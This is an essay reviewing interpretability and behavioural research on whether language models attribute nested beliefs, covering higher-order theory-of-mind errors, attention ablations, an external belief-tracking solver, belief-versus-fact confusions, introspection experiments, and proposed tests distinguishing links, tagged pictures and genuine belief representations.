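You and colleagues then studied how two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, produce their direct answers. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's were the correct answer to a shorter chain. In the cake story, one such error would be "fridge", which is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. At second order, most errors were the last-named person's own belief, such as where Ben thinks the cake is instead of where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is.

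To find out which parts of a story an answer depended on, the researchers blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph at a time and measured how much the answer's log probability fell, in nats. A drop of 12 nats makes the answer about 160,000 times less likely.

When the models answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event caused a drop of 16.7 nats for Gemma and 12.1 for Qwen. Hiding a paragraph that settled a shorter chain caused a drop of 0.5 nats or less. When a wrong answer matched a shorter chain, the paragraph that settled that chain mattered most in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen's, and hiding the paragraph that should have decided the answer made almost no difference. The models therefore based these answers on the wrong part of the story.

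Even a perfect reasoner could lose the paragraph about the fridge and still work out that Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan last saw the cake together when it was on the table, so the small effect of the other paragraphs in correct answers doesn't show that the models skip the intermediate people. The errors are more informative, because they are what one would expect if the models registered all the names but failed to keep track of each person's place in the chain. However, You et al. caution that their experiments don't rule out nested representations in the intermediate steps.

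Accuracy also depended heavily on whether a shortcut was available. On questions above first order, Gemma scored 64% and Qwen 56% when the answer matched the answer to a simpler question, but both scored 10% when it didn't.

### Do human limits count against a system?

Taken literally, Evans's constraint requires unlimited nesting. Someone who can think that the cake is on the table, and who has the concept of belief, can think that Dan believes it is there. That is a thought too, so they must also be able to think that Carol believes that Dan believes it, and so on without end. But nobody can follow a chain of twenty people, and it would be absurd to conclude that nobody attributes beliefs. So the constraint has to concern what a thinker can do in principle, apart from limits on memory and attention.

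In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note that linguists similarly attribute people's trouble with deeply nested clauses to limited memory, not to a limit on what grammar allows. Griffiths and colleagues think some failures of neural networks may have a similar explanation. People are also imperfect at combining parts by rule, so a standard that only an exact symbol system could meet would exclude people too.

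This excuse needs evidence in each case, because otherwise it could explain away any failure by any system. If limited memory causes the errors, they should decrease with more working space, increase with depth, and not depend on who is involved. Extended reasoning helped the four models a great deal at fourth and fifth order, so their failures at those depths are poor evidence that they can't attribute beliefs, just as the human scores are poor evidence that people can't.

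Failure at second order is more worrying. Swapping Ann and Bob in "Ann thinks Bob knows" is a second-order task, and a system that answers about Bob's own belief has ignored Ann. A person might make this error through carelessness, but a system that made it whenever the two beliefs differed would fail the test for swapped roles. Averages over four models can't show whether any one of them does this. An experimenter would have to ask a single system both versions of many questions and check whether its answers change as the story requires.

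The format of a question can make a system look more or less able than it is. When You and colleagues offered seven possible answers, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 34.0% to 92.4% on the prose stories, while GPT-6 Sol barely changed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got worse. Random guessing would score about 14%, so it can't explain Claude's result. Claude may have had the necessary information but failed to use it when answering freely, a possibility Vegner and colleagues warn about. The options may also have helped it rule out answers. For Gemma and Qwen, the experiments suggest that elimination became more important as the questions got deeper.

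### Reasoning in text and an outside solver

If a model recombines attributions only when it can write out its reasoning, some of the structure may be in the text. A model can write "Ben left before Amy used the oven", then use that sentence several steps later to answer a question about Carol. The same network computes each written step, using words that also occur in other sentences. Evans's constraint doesn't require a thought to be complete in a single step, and people also work through long chains of beliefs slowly. So written reasoning is not an objection by itself, provided that the written steps help produce the answer.

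HopTrace, a method by You and colleagues, went further and moved part of the work outside the network. A language model reads a story once and turns it into a list of records. Each record contains the object's location, who learned it, and who is aware that others learned it. A short program then answers every question by searching backwards for the latest record that covers the question's chain of names. Average accuracy on the prose stories was 70.3% at fourth order and 81.0% at fifth. With extended reasoning, it was 83.2% and 85.8%. When the researchers gave the program correct records for 90 of the questions, it answered all 90 correctly.

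The program supplies nearly the kind of recombination that the grid requires. Its rule doesn't mention Amy or the cake, so it works for any names, in any order, at any depth. But it covers only beliefs about the value of a specified fact, such as an object's location. It can't handle uncertainty, partial trust or beliefs that someone infers from indirect clues, and a system that could attribute only beliefs about locations would meet Evans's constraint in a narrow domain at best. The program also depends on the language model to produce accurate records. When a record left out the fact that one person had noticed another watching, the program consistently gave the wrong answer.

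To see how much the program contributed, You and colleagues had the language models apply its rules themselves. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the full method, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 34.4%. The first two models could combine perspectives once the records were explicit, so the program mainly reduced the work they had to do. The other two couldn't do this reliably without the program. If a system built on one of those two attributes nested beliefs at all, the attributer is the model, the records and the program together, and a researcher who examined only the network's activations would be looking for the structure in the wrong place.

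## Does anything in a network mark a belief as a belief?

A network that can attribute the same content to Sally and to Anne might still treat "Sally thinks" as just another label, like "in the kitchen". Suppose researchers have found a state in a language model that drives its correct answer about Sally. A probe reads "basket" from it, and when they swap in the same state from a story in which she watched Anne move the marble, the model answers "box". At least three descriptions fit what they have found:

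- The state is a link. It ties the name "Sally" to the attribute "basket", and when a question mentions Sally, the network gives the place tied to her name.
- The state is part of a tagged picture. The network has a second picture of the room, with the marble in the basket and a tag for Sally. Questions about Sally draw on that picture, and questions about the room draw on the network's own.
- The state represents a belief as a belief. It stands for Sally's taking the marble to be in the basket, which could be false. The network predicts where she will look because people act on what they take to be true.

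All three descriptions predict the answer "basket". All three also explain the swap, which could have linked Sally to the box, moved the marble in her picture or changed what she believes. None of them predicts a change in the answer about where the marble really is. So experiments that only swap one value for another, as most of those in the lookback study did, can't distinguish them.

### Detecting something and representing it

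In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) draw a similar distinction for a model's reports about its own states. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. Its reports may be reliable, but the program only connects a detector to a sentence, and nothing in it has to represent the activations as activations.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector for a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought, which they sometimes did. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open-weight models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept, by saying that the model was obsessed with it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when they could answer that the prompt had manipulated them, the models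 couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Their reports seem to have tracked whether something was unusual, not whether someone had changed their activations.

Singh and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that would make a stronger case, and all three carry over to Sally:

- The state should generalise as its supposed content does. A state for Sally's belief should work whether she saw where the marble was, heard about it or worked it out.
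- Later processing should use the state as information about that content, for example to predict what Sally will say and what will surprise her.
- The content should come apart from the cue that usually triggers the state. If the cue is that Sally left the room, she might leave and get a phone call about the move, or stay and sleep through it.

They admit that this evidence would not be conclusive and that they have no direct test for whether a system represents a state as a state. Belief attribution is somewhat easier to test than introspection, because someone who believes something is true behaves differently from someone who hopes it is, and both differ from a photograph that shows it.

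### Where the descriptions disagree

These differences suggest six tests. The predictions are for the simplest version of each description.

| Test | Link | Tagged picture | Belief as belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "believes" with "hopes" in "Sally believes the marble is in the basket". Will she be surprised to find it in the box? | Same answer as for "believes" | Same answer as for "believes" | Yes for "believes", but hoping alone gives no reason for surprise |
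| Replace "believes" with "pretends". Where will she look if she needs the marble? | Basket, as for "believes" | Basket, as for "believes" | Wherever she really thinks it is |
| Replace "believes" with "knows". Does it follow that the marble is in the basket? | Same answer as for "believes" | Same answer as for "believes" | Yes for "knows", no for "believes" |
| Replace Sally with a photograph from before the move. Is it mistaken about where the marble is now? | Same answer as for Sally | Yes, since both pictures differ from the room | No, it is only out of date, whereas Sally is mistaken |
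| Lois Lane believes Superman can fly, and doesn't know that he is Clark Kent. Does she believe Clark Kent can fly? | Yes if the link is to the man, no answer if it is to the name | Yes, unless her picture has two men in it | No |
| Sally missed the move and wants a container with no marble in it. Where will she go? | Basket | Box | Box |

Someone who prefers the tagged picture can give Lois's picture two men or add a second tag for the attitude, but the result is then close to Leslie's format. The remaining dispute is over Perner's requirement that the network treat the content as a claim about the actual room. The photograph test addresses this requirement, and a misleading sign would be a useful addition.

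Correct answers to all six questions would be good evidence, but a model could produce them by learning the usual consequences of each verb separately. The stronger form of each test therefore changes an internal state and checks which answers change as a result.

### Models that check the fact instead of the belief

The best-known results on the word "believe" are behavioural. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues asked 24 language models 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*. The most recent models were more than 90% reliable at judging whether a statement was true, but they had trouble when a user put "I believe that" in front of a false one. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release with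 the same title as the study, warns that this weakness matters in medicine, law and science, where people need to tell opinions from facts.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, asked ten open-weight models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", using 500 true and 500 false statements as X. The right answer is always yes, but the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when X was true. When the questions were repeated with 17 other expressions in place of "believe", the gap ranged from 50 points for "vaguely remember" to −14 for "seriously doubt".

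The models' written reasoning suggests why. In about 43% of the cases that Nguyen and Salim sampled, the model mainly checked whether X was true. On false statements, the answers in these cases were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% in the other cases. Checking X probably also explains the reversal for "doubt". If X is false, a model that checks X concludes that the user is right to doubt it, and so says yes.

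To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim told the models either to check the facts or not to. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about false statements:

| Expression | No instruction | Told to check | Told not to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
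| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

They conclude that the models have the ability but confuse two tasks. That seems right, but the ability is modest. A model can answer "Do I suppose that X?" by matching the question's wording to the statement's, so a correct answer doesn't show that it distinguishes supposing from hoping.

Nguyen and Salim also reduced the models' attention from the answer to the words of X. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false statements rose from 59% to 71%, while the model's ability to say whether X was true hardly changed. The other nine models improved little or not at all. This intervention weakens the influence of the content, so it provides little evidence about how a network represents the attitude. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

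### "Thinks" and "looks for"

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, compared two ways of asking about the same belief. They gave 41 open-weight models 192 short passages in which one character moves an object that another, such as John, has put somewhere. John either sees this or is away. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence, either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". For each passage they computed

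log odds = log p(start) − log p(end)

where p(start) and p(end) are the probabilities that the model gives to the book's old and new places. A positive value means that the model favours the old place, which is right only if John missed the move.

After correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 41 models gave reliably different answers depending on whether John had seen the move. The best were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one passage. The average model scored 56.4%, and accuracy rose about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The largest models in the main analysis had only 32 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, for example, every model answered the standard false-belief questions almost perfectly.

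Both the models and the people were also more likely to choose the old place after "thinks" than after "looks for", even though John's situation was the same. Trott and colleagues suggest that people tend to write "John thinks" when what he thinks is doubtful or false, and that models learn this from text. The verb's effect on people was in the middle of the range for the models, but whether John had seen the move affected people more than it affected any model.

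The verb "thinks" is a cue that what follows may be false. A researcher who compared activations for "John thinks" and "John looks for" might find a direction that separates them and mistake it for the network's mark of belief, when it only tracks how writers use the verb. Comparing "thinks" with "hopes" has the same problem, because the two words differ in many ways besides the attitude they express.

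### One switch for paintings, memories and beliefs

Interventions by Steele and colleagues come closer to the question of whether a network marks beliefs. In their stories, Anna believes that a cup is blue and in reality it is red. The model completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They found two parts of the activations that do different jobs:

- The value slot carries a colour. A slice trained to change the colour that Anna believes the cup to be had 87% to 95% as much effect on the answer about its real colour. The slot therefore has no working mark of whose colour it is.
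- The router, at the end of the question, selects which colour the model reports. When they copied a router from a story about a different object in a different colour, the model never gave that other colour. It switched between the cup's believed colour and its real one.

A router for belief worked poorly as a router for reality, and vice versa. In one model, a router trained with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it didn't depend on one word. A probe at the colour word in the same model could distinguish sentences about belief from sentences about reality. The network carried that information there, but the value slot didn't use it.

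This might look like a mark of belief, located in the router. In a companion paper, Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, asked whether the router is specific to belief. They replaced "Alice believes the cup is green" with phrases such as "In the painting", "Yesterday" and "If things were different". They trained a slice to control the answer in one kind of context, used it unchanged in the others, and measured the result with an index:

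T = (f_other − f_random) / (f_own − f_random)

Here f_own is how often the slice changes the answer in the context it was trained on, f_other is how often it does so in other contexts, and f_random is the rate for a random slice of the same size. T is 0 if the slice transfers no better than a random one and 1 if it transfers perfectly. T was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. Belief was no more separate from the other contexts than they were from one another. If any context was unusual, it was paintings, because slices trained on them transferred less well.

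This is the closest existing experiment to replacing Sally with a photograph and then testing internal states. It favours the tagged picture, because these models represent Alice's belief as one more context in which the cup has a different colour.

All three models are small, which weakens the experiment's evidence against a mark of belief. The work on belief and reality had found that models of this size don't reliably infer a belief from what a character saw, while models with 7 billion parameters do. The experiment avoided this difficulty by stating Alice's belief outright. A network with no grasp of belief beyond "Alice's colour for the cup" could have produced the same results, and a more capable network might produce different ones.

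Leslie could also accept a shared router, since his format has a separate place for the attitude. A transformer can easily keep the attitude separate too, because attention can go back to the word "believes" whenever a later step needs the attitude, so the router may never need to carry it.

Larger models also provide some evidence that routers can be specific. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, a router for "used to believe" had no effect on what the character believes now, although both used the same value slot. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two contexts such as a belief and a painting would also prove distinct when compared directly. Even models that handled other changes to the attitude had trouble with "might believe". Given that Alice believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, they often answered "red" when asked what colour she might believe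 it is.

### When the believer doesn't recognise the object

The Lois Lane test relies on the same difference between belief reports and plain statements of fact as Leslie's example of Sarah-Jane and the prime minister. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) looked for this difference in GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, two early language models. It used pairs of sentences that differ only in how they refer to something:

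- "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent.
- "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, since she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space.

A probe on the models' activations sorted such pairs perfectly, but it could have done so just by detecting verbs like "wants". The researchers therefore joined the two kinds of clause into one sentence, so that every pair contained both kinds of verb and the probe had to work out which clause the change affected. Accuracy fell to about chance, at 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large.

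These models are far behind current ones, so the failure is mainly useful as a warning about method. The probe got its perfect score by detecting the verb. The study also didn't change any activations, and it tested verbs such as "wants" but not predictions of what a character without the relevant information would do. Steele and colleagues note that their stories, too, never give one object two names.

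### From belief and desire to action

Beliefs play their role in combination with desires, so a state that affects only reports about Sally's beliefs would play very little of a belief's role. A result from Steele and colleagues shows that this could happen. They gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. A slice trained to change the reported colour did so every time, but it never changed who the model said should get the object. A slice trained on the recipient changed the recipient every time and the reported colour 32% of the time. The two effects were less clearly separated in Falcon3.

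The experiment involved a plain fact, not anyone's belief. If belief attributions work the same way, a researcher could change "basket" to "box" in "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" and find that the model still predicts that she will walk to the basket. Steele and colleagues say their belief experiments don't test predictions of action.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models act in repeated games against computer opponents. In one game, the model plays an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect. When the models were told to predict the employer's choice first, GPT-4.1 was right more often than chance, DeepSeek's model was at chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash was below it. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to its opponent and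 did better than people. Predicting the opponent matters in these games, but a player can often do this by finding patterns in the opponent's past moves, without representing what the opponent believes.

### The experiments that are missing

None of these interventions compares belief with hoping, wanting, pretending or knowing. None uses a misleading sign or an object that the believer fails to recognise. None involves changing the network's state for someone's belief and then asking the network what that person will do, given a stated desire. Nearly all the evidence on those tests is about models' answers, and the one study of renaming used only probes and similarity measures.

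*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) shows how an experiment on belief and desire could work. It studies a model built to predict an agent's goal from its movements, with one channel for the agent's belief and another for its desire. The researchers keep the observed path fixed, edit one channel and see how the predicted goal changes. They also give a simulated agent the same edited mental state and compare the goal it chooses with the model's prediction. The designers built the two channels into this model, but researchers would first have to find them in a language model.

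For Sally, they would need a state for what she believes and another for what she wants, and would have to change them independently. The predicted destinations are:

| | Sally believes the marble is in the basket | Sally believes the marble is in the box |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the marble | Basket | Box |
| She wants the container without the marble | Box | Basket |

Changing Sally's belief should reverse the prediction in both rows, but in opposite directions. A fixed link between Sally and a place can't produce this pattern, but a tagged picture can if the network also has a process that uses the picture to plan.

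To distinguish the tagged picture from a belief represented as a belief, researchers need to change the attitude. They could look for a slice that they can alter to change the network's representation from "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" to "Sally hopes the marble is in the basket" without changing the content. The model should then stop predicting that she will be surprised to find the marble in the box, and might predict that she will be disappointed. The same slice should work for Anne, and for beliefs about train times. To check that it doesn't just carry the cue from the word "thinks", they should also test it on stories without verbs like "thinks" or "hopes", where the model has to work out the attitude from what the characters see and do.
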